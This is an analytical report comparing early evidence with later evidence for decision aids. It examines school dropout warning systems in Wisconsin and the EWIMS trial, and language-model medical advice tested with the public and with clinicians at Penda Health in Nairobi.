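A school counsellor who sees a warning about a pupil doesn't have to act on it, unlike a judge, who must make a decision about the defendant the same day they see a risk score. The counsellor may also have little help to offer.

Early-warning systems flag pupils who may not finish high school. The US Education Department's *Early warning systems brief* lists attendance, behaviour and course performance as powerful predictors. Some systems use fixed limits, such as the one in Pasco County, Florida, which labels a pupil "at risk" after seven absences and "off track" after 18 (*Do Early Warning Systems Work?*, Harvard Center for Education Policy Research). Others calculate a score from dozens of facts about the pupil and the school. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) report in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that 52%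 of schools in a federal survey had some kind of system by 2014–15.

A flag doesn't show why a pupil is struggling, so staff have to find out and then choose a response. The Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS), a programme from the American Institutes for Research (AIR), sets out seven steps for this. A school assigns roles to a team, which then uses a data tool, reviews the flags, interprets them, arranges help, monitors the pupils' progress and refines the process.

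### The 73-school trial

Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, tested EWIMS in 73 high schools in three Midwestern states, with 37,671 pupils in their first or second year. They randomly assigned 37 schools to start the programme in 2014–15 and 36 to carry on as usual for a year before starting. The study was close to a randomised roll-out, although the schools got training and three site visits, which is more support than a school buying a data tool might get.

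| After one year | Schools with EWIMS | Other schools | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of school time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

In a school with 500 pupils in these two years, that means about 20 fewer chronically absent pupils and 25 fewer who fail a course. People sometimes understate this result. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, mention the effect on absence but not the one on course failure.

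The gains are hard to explain, because most schools barely carried out the programme. Only two carried out all of it at a moderate or high level, and eight stopped during the year, according to REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*, a summary from the federally funded laboratory behind the trial. Staff lacked time and had trouble importing data, and team members left. Schools with the programme were more likely to have a team for at-risk pupils, but they did not review data more often than the other schools or offer more or different help.

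Perhaps the teams talked to more pupils, or directed existing help to those who needed it most. Chance may also have contributed, since only two of the five outcomes improved significantly. Those two are not independent evidence, because pupils who miss a lot of school also tend to fail courses.

The trial did not measure graduation, and it could not have compared schools with and without EWIMS through to graduation, because the other schools were due to start the programme a year later. Pupils who miss school and fail courses graduate less often, but Faria and colleagues pointed out that this is only a correlation, so improving attendance may not improve graduation. The share of pupils short of credits was equal in both groups of schools, which is a discouraging sign.

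Evidence for ESSA, a site that rates school programmes, gives the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS) its "strong" rating based on the absence result. The rating fairly describes the trial's design, but a head teacher could easily read it as strong evidence that the programme prevents dropout.

### Wisconsin's statewide scores

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023, gave pupils in grades 6 to 9 a score from 0 to 100. The score estimated each pupil's percentage chance of graduating within four years of starting high school, based on how similar pupils had done in earlier years. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains how the software turned scores into risk labels. The software added and subtracted a margin of error, usually about three points, and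 compared the resulting range with a cut-off of 78.5. A pupil scoring 74 had a range of 71 to 77, entirely below the cut-off, and was labelled high risk. A score of 77 meant moderate risk because its range included the cut-off, and a score of 83 meant low risk because its range was entirely above it.

In its guide for schools, *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, the department compared a flag to a car's "check engine" light. It advised schools to combine the score with their own information and to give more intensive services to pupils at risk. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received.

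Perdomo and colleagues compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with the pupils' later outcomes. The AUC was 0.80, somewhat below the 0.86 in early work on the system but higher than the AUCs of most of the court scores in the previous section. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and just under 70% of high-risk pupils.

Most pupils with a high-risk label still graduated on time. About 11% of pupils got that label and 6% got the moderate one. Out of 1,000 pupils, roughly 110 were labelled high risk, and about 33 of them did not graduate on time. Another 10 pupils from the moderate group and about 25 from the low-risk group also did not graduate on time. The high-risk label therefore identified about half of the pupils who did not graduate on time, and the two labels together identified a little over six in ten, as the department had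 promised.

The scores ranked pupils well but were much too pessimistic. Among White pupils with a score of about 35, some 80% graduated. Successful help for pupils flagged by the warnings would make the scores look too pessimistic, but no known school programme raises graduation by 45 points. The error was smaller for non-White pupils, who had an 80% graduation rate at a score of about 60. A counsellor who worked up from the lowest score would therefore have reached White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

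### Comparing pupils around the cut-off

Perdomo's team used the cut-off as a natural experiment to estimate whether a high-risk label helped. They compared pupils whose ranges ended just below 78.5, who were labelled high risk, with pupils whose ranges ended just above it, who were labelled moderate risk.

The researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the lines at that point. Comparing the average rates on the two sides would have biased the result against the label, because pupils with lower scores graduate less often with or without it. The analysis covered only the districts where staff had logged in to the system at least once a year, about two-thirds of the total. Pupils on the two sides had similar attendance, race and family income, and scores were not bunched on one side in a way that would suggest manipulation.

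The method can use only pupils close to the cut-off. In the main analysis, these were the 1,888 of 215,000 pupils who were within one point of it. The researchers repeated the analysis with narrower and wider bands.

| Distance from the cut-off | Pupils | Effect of a high-risk label on graduation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to half a point | 952 | +5.7 points (−4 to 15.5) |
| Up to one point | 1,888 | +4.8 points (−2.0 to 11.6) |
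| Up to two points | 3,461 | +2.4 points (−2.5 to 7.3) |

Perdomo and colleagues describe their conclusion as insensitive to the width of the band. This is true in that every interval includes zero, but the estimate halves when the band doubles. A wider band gives a more precise estimate but depends more on the assumption that the lines are straight, so neither estimate is clearly better. Moving from low to moderate risk had an estimated effect of 2.2 points (interval −2.7 to 7.1).

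The warnings may still have helped. The standard error in the main analysis is about 3.5 points, so a true gain of five points would have reached statistical significance only about three times in ten. Five points is roughly the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th, so a gain of that size would matter a great deal to the pupils concerned. It would be hard to notice in the statewide rate, however. With 65,000 pupils in a grade and 11% of them at high risk, a gain of 4.8 points among those pupils would mean about 340 more graduates a year and raise the state's rate by half a point.

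The comparison also measures the effect of the label, not of the whole system. Staff could see the scores, and schools could set their own cut-offs. A counsellor with time for 20 pupils might start with the lowest scores and never reach those near the cut-off. In each case the system could help pupils without producing any jump at 78.5.

Comparing pupils with and without a high-risk label can also overstate the benefit of the warnings. Suppose a counsellor's attention adds four percentage points to a pupil's chance of graduating, and two nearly identical pupils would otherwise have shared it, gaining two points each. If only one is labelled high-risk, that pupil may gain four points and the other nothing. The researchers would find a four-point jump, but the expected number of graduates would be unchanged. Something similar happened in Virginia, where risk scores shifted jail places from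 one group of offenders to another.

### Predicting from the school alone

Perdomo's team then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all their data and another only on facts about the school and district, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. For each model, they selected the 11% of pupils it rated most likely to drop out. Of the pupils selected using all the data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected using only school and district data.

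School data predict so well because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by race and income. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and over 90% of the pupils in those five qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Within most schools, even the model that used data on individual pupils gave most of them nearly the same chance of graduating. The researchers warned against assuming the same is true in places as different as New York City.

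"Nearly as well" somewhat overstates the school model's performance. The difference in AUC was 0.08, or roughly 0.80 against 0.89. Per 1,000 pupils chosen, the school model found 320 who would not graduate on time and the full model found 390. The test may also have favoured the school model. The team trained both models on a random 80% of pupils and tested them on the rest, so a test pupil's classmates were usually in the training data. The school model could therefore partly learn how that year group had turned out, information a real system would not have in advance.

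Perdomo and colleagues argue that the gap in accuracy is irrelevant to graduation rates, because neither group is close to certain to graduate. If help adds five percentage points to every pupil's chance of graduating, then helping 1,000 pupils produces 50 more graduates whichever model chose them. This argument depends on help benefiting both groups equally. If help instead enables one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise drop out to graduate, it produces about 49 more graduates with the full model and 40 with the school model, which makes individual data worth having. The school model could also produce more graduates than the full model, since the pupils it chose had better attendance and test scores and may be easier to help. Nobody has measured whether one group benefits more than the other.

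Choosing pupils by their school also misses those who are struggling in good schools. In the test data, 10% of all pupils had a predicted chance of graduating below 90% under the full model but were outside the school model's high-risk group. But a state can use school data to decide where to pay for smaller classes or better buildings, which it can't give to one pupil at a time.

### Flags without help

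The trial and the Wisconsin study are compatible because they measured different outcomes under different systems. Faria and colleagues measured one year of attendance and grades under a programme that gave staff a procedure to follow. Perdomo and colleagues measured graduation four years after a system labelled students and left the response to schools. The results are disappointing because people expected good predictions of dropout to reduce it noticeably. In 2016, Jared Knowles, who built Wisconsin's model, was already looking at how to make prediction more useful in reducing dropout. *Delivery of State-Provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016) discusses EWIMS alongside ways for the state to strengthen its own system.

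A simple example shows why accuracy isn't enough. Suppose a state flags 1,000 pupils, 700 of whom would graduate anyway. Counsellors have time to help 200, and their help raises a pupil's chance of graduating by ten points. That produces 20 more graduates, an increase of two points for the whole group. A more accurate model would flag a different 1,000, but counsellors could still help only 200, so there would still be 20 more graduates unless their help worked better for the new pupils. If counsellors were already helping the same 200, the flags would add no graduates. Accurate scores also changed few decisions in the courts, but judges there had the power to act and often chose not to.

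Pasco County's experience fits this account. Yusuf Canbolat, an analyst for the district, compared pupils on either side of its two absence limits in 2020–21 and 2021–22. The flags had no overall effect on attendance at either limit. According to KQED's *Early warning systems fall short in combating absenteeism at school*, 28% of pupils were at risk and 16% were off track in those years, and the schools could not respond to them all, so they concentrated on the most severe cases.

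Among better-off pupils, the off-track flag reduced chronic absence from 5.9% to 4.0%, according to Harvard CEPR. CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024), a policy brief on the same study, gives a smaller reduction of 1.3 points, or 22%. Poorer pupils did not benefit, and Canbolat told Education Week (2024) that they are more likely to have jobs or look after siblings, which a call from the school doesn't change. The explanation is sensible, but it rests on a subgroup in one district during the pandemic. The Wisconsin estimates don't settle whether poorer pupils benefit less. For pupils who qualified for free or cheaper lunches, a high-risk label had a smaller estimated effect on graduation than for all pupils (2.8 points against 4.8), but a moderate-risk label had a larger one (4.4 against 2.2), and all four intervals include zero.

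Wisconsin withdrew its scores on 12 October 2023. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts that it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs, and did not mention any evaluation. The state's on-time graduation rate reached 92% in 2024–25, the highest since the current measure began in 2009–10, according to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. This does not show that the scores were useless, because most of that year's graduates were in middle school while the system was still running. In Michigan, graduation rates rose for every group of pupils in 2023. AIR's *Supporting Student Success Through Early Intervention* claims that EWIMS helped to raise them, but without a comparison state nobody can tell how much of the rise, if any, came from the warnings.

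## Language models as a source of medical advice

A school warning leaves staff to work out what is wrong and what to do. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can suggest both in ordinary language. Patients can consult one directly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which one in six American adults did so at least once a month. A clinic can also build a model into its records software to check what its staff write. The two uses need separate evidence because trained clinicians can supply facts and spot bad advice in ways most patients can't.

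### Exam questions and simulated patients

Language models are usually tested first on medical exam questions. The most widely used set, MedQA, comes from licensing exams for doctors, where the pass mark is about 60%. Models now get nearly perfect scores on such exams. But exam questions include every fact needed and a short list of possible answers, whereas patients leave things out, add irrelevant details and don't give the model answers to choose from.

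Some newer test sets use questions like those the public might type, but the mix of topics differs from what doctors see. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) found in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* that 5.5% of the questions were about managing chronic disease, while chronic conditions account for 39% of visits to doctors' offices. Self-harm and suicidal thoughts made up less than 0.7%, so a model could handle these questions badly and still have an excellent average score.

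CRAFT-MD, a test from researchers at Harvard and Stanford, has a language model converse with a simulated patient. Harvard Medical School reported in January 2025 that four models did worse in these conversations than their exam results suggested, so exam scores were a poor guide to performance even with simulated patients.

### The public with a chatbot

Bean's team tested 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024, giving each up to two of ten invented medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care. Four others listed the relevant conditions, and naming any of them counted as correct.

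The trial randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. The last group, the controls, mostly used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. Because the illnesses were imaginary, the trial measured people's judgement and not their health.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without a person in between.

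| | Named a relevant condition, model alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right care, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. Participants in the control group chose the right care about as often, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (interval 1.45 to 2.13), so they named one in somewhat under half of their answers.

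The fall from about 95% to 34% is striking, but the gap was much smaller for choosing the right care, which matters more to a patient. The models alone chose the right care in only 56.3% of cases on average, so a participant who copied their advice exactly would often have been wrong. With Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and the people using it was not statistically significant.

### Where the information was lost

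In the transcripts, information was lost in both directions between participants and models. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 69 of every 100 conversations, compared with 95 of 100 when they were given the whole scenario. This drop of about 26 occurred mostly because participants left out facts or the model misread what they wrote. Only about 34 of 100 final answers included a relevant condition, a further drop of about 35. These are net figures, since some participants may have thought of a relevant condition themselves.

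The researchers read 30 conversations closely. The participant's first message was incomplete in 16 of them, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person given the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two other participants described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a typical sign of such a bleed. GPT-4o advised that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues give this as an example of inconsistency, but it is only partly one because the symptoms described were different.

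Participants also struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these failures. Bean's team tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. For several scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the related questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using it answered the scenario correctly.

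They then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, using instructions adapted from CRAFT-MD. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or none did. Scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were not reliably hard for people, although with only ten scenarios per model the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

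By late 2026 the three models were several generations old. Models that work through a problem in steps before answering have become standard since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Such models would probably choose the right care more often on their own. They could also ask better questions, which would recover some of the facts that participants left out. But the old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could hardly have improved that result. Whether people would do better with a newer model depends mainly on how well it draws out the facts and explains its advice, which only a test with people can measure.

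### Test calls and patient calls

Hippocratic AI, a company whose AI agents talk to patients by telephone, has published a much larger evaluation, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare*. The company's chief medical officer, Bhimani (2025), reports that 6,234 licensed American clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, evaluated 307,038 calls. Hippocratic AI describes these as "test calls" by clinicians it had hired, although the title suggests routine use. It counts them separately from 1.85 million calls with patients.

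The study is therefore a very large simulation. Its size makes it good at finding rare errors, since a mistake that happens once in 10,000 calls would turn up about 30 times. But a nurse on a test call knows which symptoms matter, so such a test can easily miss the problem seen in Bean's study, where participants often didn't know.

Calls with real patients avoid this weakness. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper from the vendor Hippocratic AI, draws on 115 million live interactions and concludes that AI conversations can match or exceed the safety of human clinical communication when properly validated. But these records can't show an effect on health without a comparable group of patients who did not get the calls. Hippocratic AI also reports that patients' satisfaction rose from 8.72 to 8.95 out of 10 with a new version of its system. A before-and-after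 comparison like this can't establish that the new version caused the rise, and more satisfied patients are not necessarily healthier.

### A check on clinicians' work in Nairobi

Medical training does not guarantee that a person will use a model well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better on diagnostic problems than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

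Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, designed a tool called AI Consult that doesn't depend on clinicians asking the right question. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. An earlier version of the tool gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The later version sends the patient's record to GPT-4o whenever a clinical officer finishes a part of it, then displays a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Red shows a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, though they may still leave the decision unchanged.

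Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool's introduction at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. They randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each clinic to receive it. The design was close to a randomised roll-out, but randomised clinicians instead of sites. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

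A panel of 108 doctors reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found errors less often in the notes of clinicians who had it, by the amounts shown in the table.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (95% interval) | Reduction in the main period (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
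| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The published figures imply that in the main period the reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, and diagnostic errors in about 35% and 29%.

Clinicians largely ignored the warnings in the first month, leaving 35% to 40% of visits with an unresolved red warning. The share was about the same in the control group, where the software ran without showing its output. Penda then made the software faster, because heavy use had slowed it down. It also appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the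 control group.

Korom and colleagues call the tool's effect "significantly greater" after this push. But if the two periods are independent, the difference has a z-score of only 1.8 for treatment errors and 1.3 for diagnostic errors, both below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The figures on unresolved warnings are firmer evidence that behaviour changed, though they can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the faster software. A trial that stopped after a month would have found little effect on treatment. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with such changes in users' behaviour.

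Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. In a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

The reviewers' ratings may also overstate the improvement in care, because the reviewers saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing longer notes than those without it, about 600 characters compared with 490. Ratings improved most for history-taking, where the score depends heavily on what the clinician writes down. Some of the errors the tool appeared to prevent may have been omissions from the notes rather than mistakes in care.

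Patients' reactions are also a flawed measure of quality. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere when the reviewers thought they had received inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than when all their medicine was appropriate (12.3%), perhaps because the first group had received the drugs they wanted.

### The trial of patients' health

Four days after that study ended, a largely new team that included Korom and two of his Penda co-authors began a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, with patients' health as the main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers. The team counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. The doctors who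 judged these cases did not know which clinicians had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The unadjusted odds ratio for failure was 1.08, slightly against the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), in its favour.

Differences between clinics could explain why the two figures point in opposite directions. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If the clinics with many tool patients also recorded more failures regardless of the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was, much as the pandemic hid any benefit in the raw figures of the SCREEN sepsis trial.

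The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but its adjustment for differences between 16 clinics relies on fewer than 200 failures. Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 clinics. But their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker support than 14 separate estimates would be.

The trial was large enough to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which was a very optimistic target. If failures fell by only 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, they would go from 2% to about 1.7%. Detecting that reliably would take about 64,000 patients in each group, allowing for similarities among patients of the same clinician as the trial did. The result is compatible with the earlier study, but it doesn't show that fewer errors on paper lead to healthier patients.

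Reviewers of 2,000 records again judged both the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.28 to 2.36) and the treatment plan (1.71, interval 1.25 to 2.34) appropriate more often with the tool. The headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) is based on such ratings.

Several decisions that the researchers could count directly did not improve. Among patients with a fever, 42% got correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. Neither difference was significant, and the fever group had only 315 patients, but the figures are another reason to suspect that fuller notes partly explain the better ratings. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that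 no benchmark, however well designed, can settle whether a substitute measure tracks real outcomes. Reviewers' ratings cannot settle this either.

Clinicians again did not follow much of the advice. The panel examined 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought how far they followed it was unjustified in 71.6%. This trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its results may be closer to what an ordinary clinic would achieve.

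The control group may also have performed better than clinicians who had never used the tool. The trial used the same network as the earlier study, so some of its control clinicians had probably just used the tool for up to 11 weeks. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared. If those habits lasted, the trial would understate the benefit of introducing the tool somewhere new.

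Fourteen days may be too short to show some benefits. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an infant whose heart murmur a Penda clinician says she would have missed without AI Consult. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. If the clinician had missed the murmur, the child might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

### Patients and clinicians as users

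Each of the early tests of chatbots for the public overestimated how well they would do in the next, more realistic test. Models did better on exams than in simulated conversations, and simulated patients got better results with them than real people did. Bengio and colleagues likewise cite evidence that a model's accuracy alone does not reliably predict how well people do with it. At Penda, reviewers' ratings in the first study did predict reviewers' ratings in the second, but nobody yet knows whether such ratings predict patients' health.

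Bean's study and the Penda studies both used GPT-4o, so the model alone can't explain why the results differed. AI Consult received notes from a trained clinician who had examined the patient and knew which facts to record, while members of the public had to decide for themselves what to mention. Both groups passed over good advice, but Penda could see which clinicians were doing so and coach them. A company that offers a chatbot to the public has much less influence over how people use it. The ratings from Nairobi are therefore weak evidence that patients would benefit from consulting the same model at home, and Bean's results are weak evidence against giving it to clinicians.

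## Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

Reviewers rated clinicians' decisions in Nairobi higher when the clinicians had help from a language model, but the same model did not help members of the British public. Accurate advice changes an outcome only if someone acts on it and the action works.

Health researchers describe these steps as an information value chain. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records* applies the idea to shared electronic records. A clinician has to open the record, find something useful, decide differently and start a treatment or test before the patient can benefit. Each step depends on the one before, and its probability varies with the system and the setting. For a decision aid, the chain looks like this:

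benefit = chance that the aid is right where the person would be wrong × chance that the person changes course × chance that the change helps − harm from wrong advice that people follow

Suppose that in 10% of cases the aid is right and the person would be wrong. In a trial, people change their decision in 80% of those cases, and half of the changes help. The aid therefore helps in 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4%, of all cases, before subtracting any harm. In ordinary practice, people change their decision in 30% of those cases and 30% of the changes help, so the aid helps in 0.10 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.9%, of all cases. More than three-quarters of the benefit is lost, even though the same software is just as accurate.

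Harm then offsets a larger share of the benefit in practice. If wrong advice causes a bad outcome in 0.5% of cases in both settings, it cuts the benefit by an eighth in the trial, from 4% to 3.5%, and by more than half in practice, from 0.9% to 0.4%.

An accuracy test doesn't show how much an aid adds to a person's judgment, because it also counts cases the person would have got right anyway. For example, many of the Epic score's correct alerts at Michigan were for patients doctors were already treating.

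The second link can be weak even in a laboratory. In *Clinically missed cancer* (2012), Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues had eight radiologists read 300 old mammograms, 66 of them with cancers that the original readers had missed. On average, the radiologists ignored 71% of the software's correct marks. The early estimates from old films imply that radiologists would find about 20% more cancers if they acted on every correct mark, but only about 6% more if they acted on 29% of them. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different sets of films.

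### The seven cases compared

The table gives the best-supported cause of disagreement in each case. "Conjecture" marks an explanation that nobody has tested directly.

| Case | First evidence | Later evidence | Direction of disagreement | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older mammogram software | Accuracy on old films, reader studies, sequential readings | Non-randomised comparisons in routine practice | Gain in detection no longer visible | Radiologists ignored correct marks; too many false marks as the reason is conjecture |
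| Polyp detection | Unblinded randomised trials | Small practice studies, then a randomised roll-out | Gain seemed to vanish, then proved about half as large | Small samples at first; different products and patients for much of the rest |
| Epic sepsis score | Developer's accuracy test | Outside accuracy tests on hospital records | Accuracy shrank | Labels and timing that depended on doctors' own suspicions |
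| Kidney-injury alerts | Before-and-after studies | Randomised trials | Fall in deaths disappeared | Changes over time and altered recording; the share of each is conjecture |
| Court risk scores | Simulation on past bail cases | Studies of state policies and a randomised trial | Predicted gains did not appear | Judges' overrides |
| Dropout warnings | Accuracy on past records and a one-year randomised trial | Comparison of pupils around a cut-off | Better attendance, but no clear gain in graduation | Different outcomes and a small sample; lack of help is conjecture |
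| Medical advice from language models | Exams and simulated patients | Randomised trials with the public and with clinicians | No gain for the public; better ratings but no clear gain in health at clinics | Users left out facts or passed over good advice |

Only the polyp and kidney rows compare randomised trials with practice data on the same outcome. Results in practice looked worse than in the trials for polyp detection but better for kidney alerts, so these two cases give no reason to expect that results will always be worse in practice. In most of the other rows, the first tests measured nothing beyond an early link in the chain, while the later studies measured a later link.

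When a decision aid does better in controlled tests than in use, a buyer needs to know whether its true effect differs between the two settings or whether the gap comes from bias. Better training or fewer alerts might restore a benefit that was lost in practice, but not if the benefit seen in the tests was only a result of bias.

### Causes that change the true effect

The simplest explanation for a lost benefit is that people don't use the aid. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, pooled 55 studies of medical aids that clinicians were free to ignore. Clinicians used them on 34.2% of the occasions when they could have (interval 23.2% to 47.1%). Another 388 studies would have qualified for the review but did not report use. So for most such aids, nobody can tell whether a poor result is due to bad advice or to clinicians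 not using the aid.

Usage logs from both settings would settle the matter if they recorded whether the advice appeared and what the person did next. In the courts, records of judges' decisions provide this information, which is why overrides are one of the better-established causes in the table. At Stanford, the logs ruled out low use of the polyp software.

Stanford's endoscopists didn't distrust the software either. In *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024) surveyed 22 of the 24 after the study ended. Most said they had been enthusiastic from the start, and 72% wanted to keep the device. Before they learned the results, 43% thought it had improved their performance, although the group's detection rate had not risen. Users' impressions are therefore a poor substitute for logs and outcomes. When the researchers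 showed the endoscopists the results and asked them to explain why, they did not agree on an explanation.

People may also misunderstand advice that they do read. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, told 28 radiologists how common cancer was, how often a program detected it and how often the program gave false alarms. The radiologists then estimated the chance of cancer from the program's result, without seeing a mammogram. For example, if five women in 1,000 have cancer, and a program detects every case but wrongly flags 5% of the other women, a positive result means a 9% chance of cancer. Across all the combinations tested, the radiologists' estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high. That error should make radiologists follow too many of a program's marks, so it can't easily explain why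 Nishikawa's readers ignored correct ones. Only three of the 28 radiologists specialised in mammography, and in practice radiologists also see the image.

#### Too many alerts

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* attributes the failure of the older mammogram software to its one or two false marks per case. People plausibly stop looking carefully when nearly every mark is wrong, but confirming this would require testing whether they look more carefully when there are fewer marks.

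*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways in which alerts could wear clinicians out. They may have too much information to sort through, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Better sorting would help with overload, and fewer repeats would help with desensitisation.

Most of the evidence on alert fatigue is observational. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that doctors at two large academic centres overrode 83.3% of allergy warnings in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each further alert in a visit. If those falls compound, clinicians accept a fourth alert about a third as often as a first. But patients who set off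 four alerts differ from those who set off one, and more of their alerts may deserve an override. In a British study, nurses with over 20 alerts per shift reported more overrides, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* questions this finding because the study relied partly on self-reports from a single period.

A better test would randomly assign some clinicians a stricter alert threshold, then compare how the two groups respond to the alerts that both receive. If the clinicians with fewer alerts act on more of the correct ones, alert volume is one cause of clinicians ignoring correct alerts.

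#### Being watched

Being watched by researchers can inflate the measured benefit of detection software in a randomised trial only if it makes endoscopists try harder when the software is on. If observation raises detection by five points both with and without the software, the difference between the groups stays the same. Many specialists suspect that endoscopists perform better in trials because they know they are being watched, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. The review *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* raises this concern and notes that every trial of detection software it covered was unblinded.

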